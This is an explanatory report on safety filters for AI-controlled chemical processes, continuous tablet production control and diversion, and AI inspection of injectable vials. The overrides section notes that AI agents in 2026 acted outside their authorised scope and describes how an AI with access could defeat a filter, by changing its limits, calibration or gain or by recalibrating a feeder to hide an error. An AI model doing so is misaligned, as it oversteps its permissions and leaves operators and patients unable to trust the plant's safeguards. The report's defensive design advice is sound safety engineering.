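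Other remedies target the interventions themselves. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) gives engineers a single setting for how aggressively the filter acts. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) has the filter make small early corrections to avoid larger ones later, which roughly halved the total intervention cost in a collision-avoidance simulation. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends keeping the filter on while the controller learns. The controller should then learn to work within the limits, but it may also learn to rely on the filter, which would make the filter part of normal control instead of a backup. For Rosenthal's column, the best remedy would have been the simpler one of moving the specification slightly away from the limit.

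### Separating the override from the AI

An override only helps if it still works when the AI fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex protects a plant only if the basic controller and the decision module run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the AI, an operating system crash can stop all three. An AI that uses up the memory or processor time could do the same without a crash. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex with the basic controller and the decision module on a separate programmable chip. The chip also needs its own power supply and must switch to the basic controller if the AI or the network stops.

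Separate hardware does not protect against a faulty thermometer that both controllers share. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex design in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. In such a design, a gauge that sticks, as one did at Buncefield, would give the AI, the backup and the switch the same wrong reading. The Tennessee Eastman experiment with the language model could not reveal this problem, because Alhazmi simulated no sensor faults and the simulated interlocks used the true state of the plant. The override needs at least its own measurement of the variable it limits, preferably from a different type of instrument. A second thermometer on the tank would let the filter use the higher of the two readings. If one read 83 °C and the other 85 °C, the filter would allow a rise of 1 °C a minute instead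 of the 1.4 °C it would allow at 83 °C.

Access rights matter because someone can defeat a filter without touching its hardware. Raising α from 0.2 to 1 would let the tank heat by 5 °C a minute at 85 °C, and changing the limit or the thermometer's calibration would also defeat the filter. In 2026, AI agents at more than one developer acted outside their authorised scope. The AI should therefore be able to send commands to the override and read its responses, but should have no account that can change the override's limits, model or software, or switch it off. The same applies to any maintenance tool the AI can operate. People who retune the AI to raise output should also need someone else's approval to change the override.

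A filter that learns from plant data needs an additional safeguard because the AI's commands affect those data. If the AI runs the process gently for months, the filter may learn a margin that is too small for rougher operation. Engineers can set a minimum margin that learning cannot reduce. They can also keep a conventional safety instrumented system underneath the filter, as Alhazmi recommends for the language model. A switch that cuts off the steam at a fixed temperature needs no process model. With its own sensor, it would still act if the filter's thermometer stuck at 83 °C.

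## Continuous tablet production: detecting and diverting bad material

A safety filter is designed to keep a process within its limits. On a tablet line, a company can also tolerate a brief fault and discard the material made during it. This automatic removal of suspect material from a production line is called diversion. It works only if the company detects the fault and knows which tablets the fault affected.

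Diversion matters most in continuous manufacturing, where powder enters one end of a line while tablets leave the other. In batch manufacturing, a company mixes all the powder for a batch and can test it before moving it to the next machine. On a continuous line, powder affected by a feeder error can reach the tablet press within minutes, long before a laboratory could report a result.

Vertex, which makes the cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi, has a well-documented continuous production line. Orkambi was the first oral solid medicine that FDA approved for continuous production, in July 2015, according to PharmTech's *Vertex Receives FDA Approval for Continuously Manufactured Drug Product*. *Process Control of Drug Product Continuous Manufacturing Operations*, by Vertex engineers Medendorp, Shapally and colleagues (2020), describes how such a line works. The paper does not name the product, but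 its two active ingredients, at 200 mg and 125 mg, match the strength of Orkambi given in FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology and Biopharmaceutics Review(s)*.

### From feeder to press

The process starts with a ready-mixed powder that contains both drugs. A screw feeder pushes it into the line. The feeder's hopper sits on a scale, and a controller adjusts the screw so that the hopper loses weight at the set rate, for example 15.6 kg an hour. The controller and the feeder's record both rely on this scale, so an error in the scale would not show up in the record.

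A granulator then binds the powder into wet granules, and six drying cells take turns drying them. Each cell fills for about three minutes, and its contents, about 815 g when dry, move on as a separate portion. After a mill breaks up the granules, a second scale, the load cell, weighs the portion. The control system rejects a portion if its weight differs by more than 20% from the weight expected from the first feeder's rate. Another feeder adds inactive ingredients in proportion to the measured weight, with a tolerance of 13%. The powder then passes through blenders to the press. The line can remove material after the mill and after the press.

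These tolerances do not apply to the dose, which is why they can look generous for a medicine. The inactive powder weighs only 22.9% as much as the granules, so adding 13% too much of it lowers the drug content by about 2.4%. A smaller portion of granules also gets less powder, which keeps the ratio right.

During early development at Vertex, granules sometimes failed to transfer completely from the dryer to the mill, while the feeder kept adding a fixed amount of inactive powder. Vertex modified the equipment to make this rarer, added the load cell to limit its effect, and began testing finished tablets with near-infrared light to detect it. These measures correspond to the three ratings in a failure mode and effects analysis: likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection.

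The near-infrared test works because different substances absorb different wavelengths. A statistical model converts the spectrum of absorbed light into an estimate of drug content. Operators tested one tablet from each portion, roughly every three minutes, and rejected the portion if the result was outside the limits.

Vertex later replaced this test with the weighings. In a comparison of ten batches, both methods gave results within 2% of the target and of each other. The near-infrared results varied more, because the method also responded to other changes in the material and process. Calibrating it had required samples from eight lots of one drug and eleven of the other. Each new supplier meant checking the model again, and an update might need a regulator's approval.

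Weighing is simpler, but it removed a detection layer that used a different method. A scale cannot distinguish drug from filler. If the ready-mixed powder contained too little drug, every tablet could be too weak even though all the weights were correct. Vertex relies on tests showing that this powder is uniform, and on daily checks of the load cells with certified weights.

A load cell that read 10% high would make the feeder add about 10% too much inactive powder. The tablets would contain about 1.8% too little drug, but the control system would still show 100% because it calculates from the same reading. The error would go undetected, but it would be small because the recipe limits the effect of a bad reading.

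A tablet's dose depends on its weight as well as its drug concentration. A tablet that is 3% too heavy, made from powder with 3% too much drug, contains about 6% too much drug. Nielsen, in *Control Strategy, Residence Time Distribution, and Real Time Release Implementation*, describes a line at Janssen that checks tablets for weight, thickness and hardness, and measures both powder and tablets with near-infrared light. The control strategy has three tiers. In normal running, the line monitors the process frequently and includes some redundant checks. During a disturbance, it rejects material until the process is back under control, and for a major fault it stops. The line presses the powder directly, without granulation, as Janssen also does for its HIV drug Prezista, according to BioPharma Dive.

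The control scheme that Medendorp and colleagues describe uses recipes, alarm limits and feedback loops, with no AI choosing the settings. The near-infrared model learned from data, but engineers fitted it in advance and updated it under formal procedures. Niazi, a secondary source, writes that Janssen added AI-driven control to the Prezista process after its original 2016 approval. Neither product is therefore evidence that a regulator approved an AI-controlled tablet line from the start.

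### Deciding which tablets to discard

When powder enters a blender, some passes straight through and some that entered at the same time circulates for minutes. The residence time distribution describes what share of the powder leaves after each length of time. Hurley, Tantuccio and colleagues (2022) measured it on a line at Merck in *Development and Use of a Residence Time Distribution (RTD) Model Control Strategy*. They dropped 100 g of extra drug into the first blender and, in separate tests, 30 g into the second, and tracked the concentration downstream.

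The simplest useful model has a transport delay, during which nothing changes at the outlet, followed by one perfectly mixed tank. Suppose a feeder delivers 20% too much drug for 60 seconds and the tank has a time constant of 80 seconds. Counting time t from the end of the delay, the error in the blend while it is rising is

blend error = 20% × (1 − e^(−t/80))

At 60 seconds it peaks at about 10.6%. Correct powder then dilutes the excess, and the error falls:

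blend error = 10.6% × e^(−(t − 60)/80)

If the limit is 5%, the blend exceeds it from about 23 to 120 seconds after the feeder error begins, so a 60-second fault produces 97 seconds of bad material. With a 90-second transport delay, the diverter has to remove the tablets that reach it between 113 and 210 seconds after the error begins.

Engineers never know these numbers exactly, so the table adds three uncertainties, one at a time, and shows how long the diverter must stay open to be sure of removing all material above the limit.

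| What the engineers allow for | Seconds after the feeder error began | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: delay 90 s, time constant 80 s, limit 5% | 113 to 210 | 97 s |
| Time constant anywhere from 60 to 100 s | 107 to 210 | 103 s |
| Also a limit of 4%, to cover measurement error | 103 to 231 | 128 s |
| Also a delay anywhere from 80 to 100 s | 93 to 241 | 148 s |

On a line making 36 kg an hour, the margin increases the diverted material from about 1 kg to 1.5 kg, and the extra half kilogram is probably good. Uncertainty about the time constant matters little at the end of the window, because a blender that mixes less produces a higher peak that also clears faster. Nielsen gives a real example of such a margin, with a 20-second grace period added to the 35 seconds from the near-infrared sensor to the diverter.

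*Using Residence Time Distributions (RTDs) to Address the Traceability of Raw Materials* (Engisch and Muzzio, 2015) applies the same mathematics to how often a sensor must measure. One reading every three minutes would have only about a 54% chance of falling within the 97 seconds of bad material. That frequency made more sense at Vertex, where the powder moved in separate portions.

Merck used its model to predict drug content from the feeder readings, updated every second. On 54 samples the typical error was 1.4% of the target, well within the 6% that the company had set as acceptable. To keep individual tablets between 85% and 115%, Hurley and colleagues tightened the rejection limits:

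lower limit = 85% + 1.645 × √(model error² + tablet weight variation²)

with the same amount subtracted from 115% at the top. They used the permitted error of 6% instead of the measured 1.4%. If tablet weights vary by 2%, this gives limits of about 95.4% and 104.6%, whereas the measured error would give 89% and 111%. The stricter limits discard more good tablets, but they still protect patients if the model becomes less accurate. Regulators accepted the strategy.

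### What ICH Q13 asks for

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023) is the international guideline on these lines. Under it, manufacturers are expected to decide in advance what starts and ends a diversion, add a justified safety margin for uncertainty in residence times and measurements, and consider how diversion itself disturbs the flow of material.

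In its examples, a feeder delivers 20% too much drug on a line that allows the blend to vary by 10%. The line can absorb this error for about 90 seconds, which implies a time constant of about 130 seconds in the single-tank model. The company keeps the tablets after a 40-second spike and need not investigate. If the spike lasts 300 seconds, the company diverts the bad material while the line keeps running.

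In the third example, 40-second spikes that are each acceptable alone recur often enough to push the blend out of range. In the single-tank model, one spike raises the error to a peak of 5.3%, but if a new one starts every minute, the third raises it to 10.7%. A program that checks each spike separately would miss this, just as the validator on the simulated chemical plant missed a series of individually acceptable moves. The European Medicines Agency suggests considering a limit on the frequency of spikes as well.

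Averaging can also hide a fault. A 20% feed error that lasts a minute changes the average over a ten-hour run by only 0.03%, so the guideline recommends averaging over periods that match how quickly the process responds.

Manufacturers also have to plan for lost measurements, such as when they recalibrate a near-infrared probe, refill a feeder or a component fails. During a refill, the hopper is gaining weight, so the scale cannot show how fast powder is leaving, and the feeder turns its screw at a set speed until weighing resumes. The incoming powder may also compress what is already in the hopper and change the flow while the feeder cannot measure it. A downstream sensor can cover the gap if it is working. Where a company releases product on sensor data, the guideline calls for alternative or additional quality checks to cover the risk from gaps.

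Regulators expect more evidence for models with more influence on quality. The companion guide that Q13 refers to grades models as low, medium or high impact. A model used only in development is low impact. One that supports process control alongside other checks is usually medium, and one whose prediction replaces a release test is high. The grade depends on use, so an AI installed as an extra monitor could move from medium to high, with no change to its code, when the company stops doing the laboratory test.

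### Monitoring many readings at once

Readings on a tablet line tend to move together. For example, when more powder flows through a blender, its motor torque usually rises. Separate alarms on flow and torque could miss a combination that never occurs in normal production. Multivariate monitoring models the usual relationships using data from good runs, often with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the readings normally vary.

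Hotelling's T-squared measures how far a new set of readings lies from the average along those directions:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

where t₁ is the distance along the first direction and λ₁ is the normal variance in that direction. The residual statistic, Q, measures what those directions fail to explain:

Q = sum of (actual reading − reading reconstructed from the model)²

Suppose flow and torque have a correlation of 0.9, and the model keeps only the direction in which both rise or fall together. If both readings are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, 1% of normal readings would have a T² above about 6.6, and 1% would have a Q above about 0.66.

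| Flow | Torque | T² | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +4 | 16.8 | 0 | T² alarm: a normal pattern, but too extreme |
| +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Q alarm: ordinary readings in an abnormal combination |
| +2 | +2 | 4.2 | 0 | No alarm |

The last row could result from a slow drift. Both readings can rise slowly by about 2.5 standard deviations before T² reaches its limit, and Q stays at zero because the readings keep their usual relationship. A drift that breaks the relationship can also go unnoticed while it is smaller than the normal noise. If engineers regularly refit the model to recent data, the definition of normal drifts too, and the alarm may never sound.

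Charts that accumulate small deviations are better at finding drift. If readings are independent, the average of 100 has a standard error of a tenth of a standard deviation, so a lasting shift of half a standard deviation stands out clearly. But these charts can't detect drift that leaves the readings unchanged, which happens when the drug content drifts one way and the sensor drifts the other way to match. Only an outside measurement can reveal that. Vertex had to compare its near-infrared test results with a laboratory method every year and after certain events.

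Nielsen used the residual statistic to check that the powder and tablets contained the right ingredients. When the developers replaced a standard inactive ingredient with lactose, the tablets' residual was 26 times the limit. This is strong evidence that the test detects a wrong ingredient, but it is little evidence of whether the test would detect a gradual change in the right one.

### When AI predicts quality or sets the process

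In its discussion paper, FDA notes that AI could control the process, predict quality during production, and support real-time release. It acknowledges that few industry standards and little agency guidance exist for developing and validating models that affect product quality. It also discusses reusing a model on a related product, which saves development time but leaves unclear how much of the original validation still applies. If an outside supplier hosts the model in the cloud, the manufacturer's existing supplier agreement may not cover the risks of AI updates.

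FDA's 2025 draft credibility framework grades a model by how much a decision depends on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that suggests when to clean a probe would need much less evidence than one that decides by itself whether patients receive the tablets.

There is little evidence from working medicine plants. In *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025) review virtual copies of processes that make biological medicines and find that most of the published process models never exchanged live data with the equipment. Niazi describes one system that can run online, a GSK model that combines fluid simulation with machine learning to estimate the quality of a vaccine ingredient, though estimating quality is easier than acting on the estimate.

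Shahab and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers trained prediction models for antibody production on low-yield runs and tested them on high-yield runs. The error rose by 50% to 80% for purely data-driven models, but by only 5% to 10% for a hybrid model that included material balance equations. An AI that optimises a process is also likely to encounter unfamiliar conditions, because a better operating point can lie outside the conditions in its training data.

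A sensor error is also harder to notice when the AI uses the sensor to control the line. If a near-infrared probe starts to read 4% low and is used only for monitoring, good tablets appear to contain 96% of the intended drug, and someone investigates. If the AI uses the probe to control the drug feeder, it adds drug until the reading returns to 100%. The tablets then contain about 104%, but the quality chart shows them on target. An ordinary feedback controller would make the same mistake, but a learned controller may combine many readings, which makes the false correction harder to trace.

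The feeder scales could reveal the error. A line that should use 90 kg of drug in ten hours would use nearly 4 kg too much, and staff could confirm this by weighing what is left in the containers. This check works only if the AI cannot mask the discrepancy by recalibrating the feeder.

An AI that changes the line's speed can also cause the diverter to open at the wrong time. In Hurley and colleagues' experiments, residence time fell as flow increased. If an AI doubles the flow in the 90-second example, the delay and the time constant roughly halve, and the bad material arrives between about 56 and 150 seconds after the feeder error begins. A diverter still using the old settings opens at 113 seconds and lets almost a minute of bad tablets through. Merck's model avoids this by calculating residence times from the flow and blender speeds, but only within the ranges Merck tested. The AI therefore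 needs to stay within those ranges, and the diverter has to receive the AI's speed changes immediately.

A model that keeps learning would make these problems harder to manage, and the draft EU rules would restrict such models in critical uses. FDA asks how a company would show that its product remains comparable after an AI changes the manufacturing conditions.

### Whether the final test is an independent backup

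A final test of the tablets before release is a good reason to tolerate some of the AI's errors, but not all of them.

A traditional laboratory test dissolves a sample of tablets and measures the drug chemically, so it does not depend on the line's scales or near-infrared probes. If a probe error has pushed every tablet to 104%, any sample will show it. However, 104% may be within specification, so the laboratory has to compare its result with the line's prediction as well as with the specification limits.

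The same test is a poor backup for brief faults. In the feeder example, 97 bad seconds in a ten-hour run affect about 0.27% of the tablets. A random sample of 30 has only about an 8% chance of including one of them. For such faults, patients depend almost entirely on the line's own detection and diversion to protect them.

Real-time release testing replaces some laboratory tests with data collected during production. Janssen has European approval to use it for continuously made Prezista, according to Pharma's Almanac's *EMA Approves Continuous Manufacture of Prezista*. Niazi reports that Janssen's change to continuous production cut the time between testing and release from 30 days to 10. Real-time release testing can cover far more tablets than a laboratory sample, but it may use the same instruments that control the process.

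In one of the European Medicines Agency's examples, the drug content used for release is calculated from tablet weight and readings from a near-infrared probe at the press. In another, a probe in the same position triggers diversion. If one probe did both jobs and an AI also used it to set the feeders, a single bad reading could cause the fault, stop the diverter from acting and pass the tablets for release. Further release tests might not catch the error. *First-Principles and Empirical Approaches to Predicting In Vitro Dissolution* describes models that use in-line measurements such as drug concentration, hardness and weight to predict how tablets will dissolve. If such a model used the same probe, a wrong concentration would affect both the drug content and dissolution results, even though they look like separate tests.

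Models for separate sensors may still share training data. Nielsen reports that Janssen's powder and tablet models use different wavelength ranges. But each identity model was calibrated on 60 samples, covering five strengths and two lots of the drug, and the two sets of samples appear to come from the same runs. Medendorp and colleagues warn that a change in particle size between suppliers can shift a near-infrared prediction even when the drug content is correct. If the calibration runs left out a new supplier's material, both models could give wrong results for it.

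| Fault | Laboratory test of 30 tablets | Release model using the controller's probe | Release model with its own probe and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute feeder error | Probably misses it | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Controller's probe reads 4% low | Shows it | Misses it | Shows it |
| New filler affects near-infrared readings | Shows the true drug content | Misses it | May also miss it |
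| Laboratory reference standard is wrong | Misses it | Misses it if calibrated with that standard | Misses it if calibrated with that standard |

The last row matters because laboratories also supply the reference values for near-infrared calibrations, so even the chemical test is not fully independent of the models it checks.

For a line under AI control, a company could keep a modest programme of laboratory tests and take some of the tablets from periods when the AI made its largest changes, or when the feeder weights and the predicted drug content were inconsistent. Random samples are still necessary, because a model can be wrong when nothing looks unusual. The people who choose the samples and hold the reference standards should not be the ones who tune the controller.

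## AI inspection of injectable vials

Makers of injectable medicines inspect every container before sale, because a sample is unlikely to include the one cracked vial in a batch of thousands. An AI that does this job doesn't control valves or feeders. It can miss a defective vial, which can hurt the person who gets the injection, or reject good vials, which can contribute to a shortage if it happens too often.

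*Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) warns that particles in an injection can cause inflammation and blood clots. *Filling the Pharmacopeial Gaps of Visual Inspection* (Narhi, Bou-Assaf and colleagues, 2021) lists unexpected visible particles among the most common reasons for recalls and FDA warning letters. It describes particles from outside the process, such as insect parts, as the most dangerous because the product may no longer be sterile. A crack can also let microbes in, and an underfilled vial may not hold the full dose.

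### How people and machines inspect a vial

A human inspector gently swirls the vial under a bright lamp and looks for particles against a white background and a black one. In the Lyon hospital pharmacy that Jambon and colleagues studied, this took about five seconds. A semi-automated machine spins the vial while the inspector views it through a magnifying lens.

A fully automated machine spins the vial and photographs it repeatedly while the liquid is still moving. A scratch on the glass stays in the same place in every image, while a particle in the liquid moves. Conventional software applies rules written by an engineer, such as a maximum size for a moving dark spot. Air bubbles also move, and glare can look like a crack, so these rules can reject good vials. In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado of the drug maker Amgen cites estimates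 that such machines reject up to 20% of good product, and sometimes more. At 20%, a batch of 500,000 vials would lose nearly 100,000 good ones.

Some of these rejected vials do contain particles. *Automated Visual Inspection*, an article on manufacturing rules, points out that machines can detect much smaller particles than people can. Because human judgement is still the reference, a vial counts as good if people can't see the particle in it.

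Deep-learning systems replace some of the rules with a neural network. Amgen trains its networks on labelled images of good and defective containers and uses them alongside the older rule-based software. The rules handle simple checks, such as the colour of the liquid, and the networks handle harder ones, such as telling glass particles from bubbles.

### What human inspectors miss

USP's *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*, a chapter of the US standards for medicines, calls visual inspection a probabilistic process, meaning the same inspector may reject a vial in the morning and pass it in the afternoon. The chance of detection depends heavily on particle size. Narhi and colleagues summarise studies that used spherical test particles, and Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine* gives figures from John Shabushnig, then at Pfizer, for a 10 mL vial of clear solution.

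| Particle size | Narhi and colleagues | Shabushnig |
|---|---|---|
| 50 µm | Below 5% for smaller particles | Slightly above 0% |
| 100 µm | 70% for particles of 50 to 100 µm | 40% |
| 200 µm | Above 95% for most larger particles | Above 95% |

The two sources differ most around 100 µm, about the width of a human hair, where small changes in conditions matter. Fedorowicz, Zerr and colleagues (2025), in *Definition of Particle Visibility Threshold in Parenteral Drug Products*, found that the container and the fill volume affect the size at which people start to see particles.

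A particle's shape also affects how easily inspectors can see it. Narhi and colleagues note that fibres can be harder to see than spheres, and that protein clumps are very hard to see because they bend light in almost the same way as the surrounding liquid. Fedorowicz and colleagues found that the visibility threshold is the same for different shapes if researchers measure a particle's visible area instead of its length. For example, a fibre 1,000 µm long and 10 µm wide covers the same area as a disc 113 µm across, so inspectors could easily miss it despite its length.

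Torbeck (2010) says well-trained production inspectors are only about 80–85% effective across the whole range of defects, and that a second and third inspection of the same lot will keep finding defects. The three operators in Jambon and colleagues' study missed nothing, but the glass particles were at least 224 µm across, and the operators had trained on the same collection of vials.

### The Knapp test

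Regulators expect an inspection machine to detect known defects at least as well as manual inspection does, but they don't require it to be perfect, since people miss defects too. The draft EU rules on AI in medicine production similarly require a model to match the process it replaces. Companies usually compare machine and manual inspection using the Knapp test, which dates from 1980. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma used the test at a French plant.

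LEO Pharma assembled a test kit in which 10% of the units contained a particle, such as glass, steel, plastic, rubber or fibre. Five inspectors each examined the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 results per unit. A unit that they rejected 45 times had a detection probability of 90%. Units with a probability of at least 70% formed the reject zone. The machine then inspected the kit repeatedly, and it passed if its average detection probability for the reject-zone units was at least as high as the inspectors' average.

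The table shows how this works with four invented vials.

| Defect | Inspectors detect it | Machine detects it | In the reject zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rubber particle | 98% | 100% | Yes |
| Medium glass particle | 86% | 100% | Yes |
| Fibre | 74% | 60% | Yes |
| Small glass particle | 40% | 90% | No |

The inspectors average 86% on the first three vials and the machine averages 86.7%, so the machine passes even though it is clearly worse at finding fibres. A company could prevent this by setting a minimum detection rate for each type of defect. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, also considers the Knapp method too limited for detailed analysis and recommends a method that estimates error rates for each unit and each inspector.

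The pass criterion also does not count false rejects. A machine that rejected every vial would score 100%, so companies need a separate limit on how many good vials a machine may reject.

LEO Pharma's product normally contains bubbles, so a machine could reject a vial with a glass particle only because of a bubble beside it, and then pass another vial that had glass but no bubble. Staff had to check about 4,000 image sequences to make sure that the machine had detected the particles themselves.

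One in ten units in the test kit is defective, which probably keeps inspectors more alert than they are on an ordinary shift. That would raise the score the machine has to meet, which would benefit patients.

### Results from deep-learning systems

Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed results in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*. Their system inspects strips of five plastic vials for damage, burns and particles. They trained its neural network only on good strips because defective ones are rare.

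The network compresses each small piece of an image into 64 numbers and then redraws the piece from them. Having seen only good vials, it should redraw a defect badly. The software scores the mismatch:

anomaly score = 1 − similarity between the original and the redrawn image

The machine rejects the strip if any piece scores above the threshold for its part of the vial. In one case the network redrew a burn as a bubble, and the mismatch exposed the burn. A defect that closely resembled a bubble would probably leave a smaller mismatch.

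The researchers tested the system on a customer's Knapp kit of 141 defective and 120 good strips. They report a "true positive" rate of 96.9% and a "true negative" rate of 94.7% without defining "positive". The reported overall accuracy fits the mix of strips better if "positive" means defective, in which case the system missed about 3% of defective strips and rejected about 5% of good ones. These two rates would be swapped if "positive" means good.

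The researchers also applied the customer's rule, which counted a strip as correctly classified if at least seven of ten inspections agreed. With adjusted thresholds, this gave about 3% misses and 4% false rejects. But the rule is generous, because a defective strip missed in three of ten inspections still counts as correctly classified, while a production line normally inspects each strip only once.

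The customer required the machine to match human inspectors on the same kit, but Ferrari and colleagues don't report the human score or compare their network with other methods. They also give no confidence intervals. With 141 defective strips, a measured miss rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 8%. The company that makes the inspection machine employs one of the lead researchers and funded the other's doctorate.

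Reports from drug makers' production lines contain less information about missed defects. SelectScience's *Syntegon validates first AI-equipped visual inspection system in production line* covers a syringe line at Amgen. Syntegon, the supplier, reports that AI raised the particle detection rate by 70% and cut false detections by 60%. If the 70% is a relative increase, the older system must have detected fewer than 59% of the particles, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. The improvement may therefore be due more to the old system's poor handling of bubbles near the syringe's stopper than to strong performance by the new one.

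In a promotional article in the trade magazine The Medicine Maker, Thermo Fisher reports that combining an AI model with human inspectors at its plant in Monza, Italy, cut false rejects by 84% and saved about 60 hours of labour per batch. The article gives no miss rate.

| System | Misses | False rejects | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues, plastic vials | About 3% | About 5% | Human inspectors, whose score they don't report |
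| Amgen and Syntegon, syringes | Detection up 70% | Down 60% | Conventional camera system |
| Thermo Fisher, vials | Not reported | Down 84% | Inspection without the AI |

Companies have a good reason to publicise their false-reject figures, because false rejects cost them money on every batch. But a company can reduce false rejects by making an inspection system less sensitive, so a false-reject figure is not evidence of safety unless it comes with a miss rate.

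### What a second check adds

Suppose a batch contains 100 defective vials. An AI that catches 98% of them leaves 2. If a second check catches 80% of defects, and its misses are unrelated to the AI's, it leaves 0.4 defective vials on average. If it misses the same defects as the AI, it leaves nearly 2. The general formula is

defects left = defects in the batch × AI's miss rate × second check's miss rate on the vials the AI missed

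The last term is usually higher than the second check's overall miss rate, even if nothing connects the two checks, because some defects are harder for both to detect. Suppose half of the 100 defective vials contain large particles and half contain small ones.

| Particles | Vials | AI misses | Person misses | Vials both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.001 |
| Small | 50 | 3.9% | 38% | 0.74 |
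| All | 100 | 2% | 20% | 0.74 |

Overall, the AI still catches 98% of defective vials and the person 80%. But together they miss 0.74 of every 100 defective vials, instead of the 0.4 expected if their misses were independent, because nearly all the AI's misses are small particles, which the person is also bad at finding.

A second inspection with the same equipment can miss the same defects as the first. In Jambon and colleagues' study, a small conventional machine inspected the same 16 vials 30 times each. It missed 23% of defects in the 50 mL vials and 95% in the 10 mL vials. It found the glass and stopper fragments in every inspection of the larger vials but in none of the smaller ones. Jambon and colleagues suspect that the machine did not stir up the particles where its camera could see them. Whatever the cause, another inspection would almost certainly have missed the fragments in the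 smaller vials too. The study used only ten defective vials and no deep learning, so its miss rates don't apply to other machines.

A neural network that analyses the same images as the conventional software will also miss any defect the camera doesn't capture. PharmTech gives the example of a heavy piece of glass that stays at the bottom of a spinning vial, where a camera aimed at the side may not see it. A more independent check would use another camera angle or handle the vial differently. For example, a machine could hold the vial horizontally, which makes heavy glass as easy to detect as lighter particles.

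The choice of vials for the second check also matters. Many companies use people mainly to inspect samples and re-examine the machine's rejects, according to Narhi and colleagues. ISPE's *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes a project that used AI to deal with false rejects of freeze-dried vials. Rechecking rejects saves good product, but it can't catch the 2 defective vials that the AI passed. If the reviewer wrongly clears 5% of the 98 defective vials the AI caught, about 5 more reach the market, bringing the total to nearly 7. Automation bias could make this worse if the reviewer sees a label such as "probable bubble" before inspecting the vial.

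Some systems make a similar tradeoff within a single inspection. Controls, Drives & Automation describes a deep-learning system at the drug company Aspen that takes up to 14 images of each ampoule and reports a particle only if several images show it. This reduces false rejects, but the system can miss a particle visible from only one angle.

### What sampling can find afterwards

After the full inspection, inspectors usually examine a random sample of the accepted vials, a step called acceptance sampling. If a fraction p of the vials is defective, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one defective vial is

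1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of vials are defective, inspectors who recognise every defect will find at least one defective vial in a sample of 315, a size found in standard sampling tables, about 96% of the time. At a defect rate of 0.1%, they will find one about 27% of the time. If they recognise only 80% of defects, the chances fall to about 92% and 22%.

Suppose the batch with 100 defective vials contains 100,000 vials. When the AI works normally, 2 defective vials remain, and the sample has less than a 1% chance of including either, so sampling can't confirm that the AI catches 98% of defects. Sampling can also easily miss a complete breakdown. If the AI passes all 100 defective vials, the defect rate is 0.1%, and a perfect inspector would still find no defects in the samples from 73% of batches. At that rate, inspectors would need to sample ten batches to have a 96% chance of finding at least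 one defect.

Two inexpensive checks would reveal a breakdown much sooner. Staff can run known defective vials through the machine at the start of each shift, and they can track how many vials it rejects. If rejects fall suddenly, someone should check the camera before assuming that the filling line has improved.

If a sample fails, the company may inspect the batch again. A European industry guide from GMP Navigator (2025) limits re-inspections to two. People can find new defects on a second pass because their attention varies, but the same AI will mostly repeat its first results, so a company that used AI for the first inspection should use a different method for the next.

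### How many defective vials a test needs

A model that misses nothing in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n defective vials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3/n

If an inspection system misses none of 300 defective samples, a company can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, also with no misses. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. An early neural-network machine, described in *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination*, caught 111 of 112 defective bottles (99.1%), but its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 4%.

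The limit applies only to the mix of defects in the test. If the 300 samples cover ten types of defect, with 30 of each, the miss rate for any one type could be almost 10%.

Inspecting the same vials repeatedly is not a substitute for inspecting more vials. A3P explains how to calculate the number of runs for a Knapp test from published tables. If people and the machine both score 88%, a kit with 80 units in the reject zone needs 12 runs and a kit with 30 units needs 31. Either way, the total is a little over 900 inspections, which is enough to compare average scores on that kit. But 30 vials represent fewer kinds of defect than 80, however many times the machine inspects them. Taking many images of the same items can also make a training set look misleadingly large. Ferrari and colleagues trained on 2,815,200 images, all from 782 strips.

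Measuring independence takes even more samples. If an AI misses 2% of defects, a test with 300 defective vials produces about six misses, and a company could use only those six to measure how often its inspectors catch what the AI misses. Getting 100 such vials would take about 5,000 defective ones. Few companies are likely to have that many, so they will usually have to rely on engineering judgement to claim that a second check is independent.

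### Rare defects, artificial defects and new glass

*Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* argues that companies can freeze a trained model and validate it with their existing methods. This is reasonable for defects that the test kit represents well but less convincing for others, because a neural network is harder to predict between test cases than a simple rule. If a rule rejects every spot larger than a set size, an engineer can be fairly sure how it will treat a spot slightly larger than the ones in the kit.

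Rare defects are the hardest to represent in a dataset. A plant may have only two examples of a particular glass flake, too few to both train and test a classifier. Ferrari and colleagues avoided the need for defective training samples by training only on good vials, but they still needed defective samples to set the thresholds and test the system.

Amgen's Delgado suggests using artificial images to enlarge a training set, including images made by another neural network. This saves time but risks circular testing. If the same program generates both the training images and the test images, the model may do well by recognising patterns specific to that program. Images of real defects should therefore be kept for the test.

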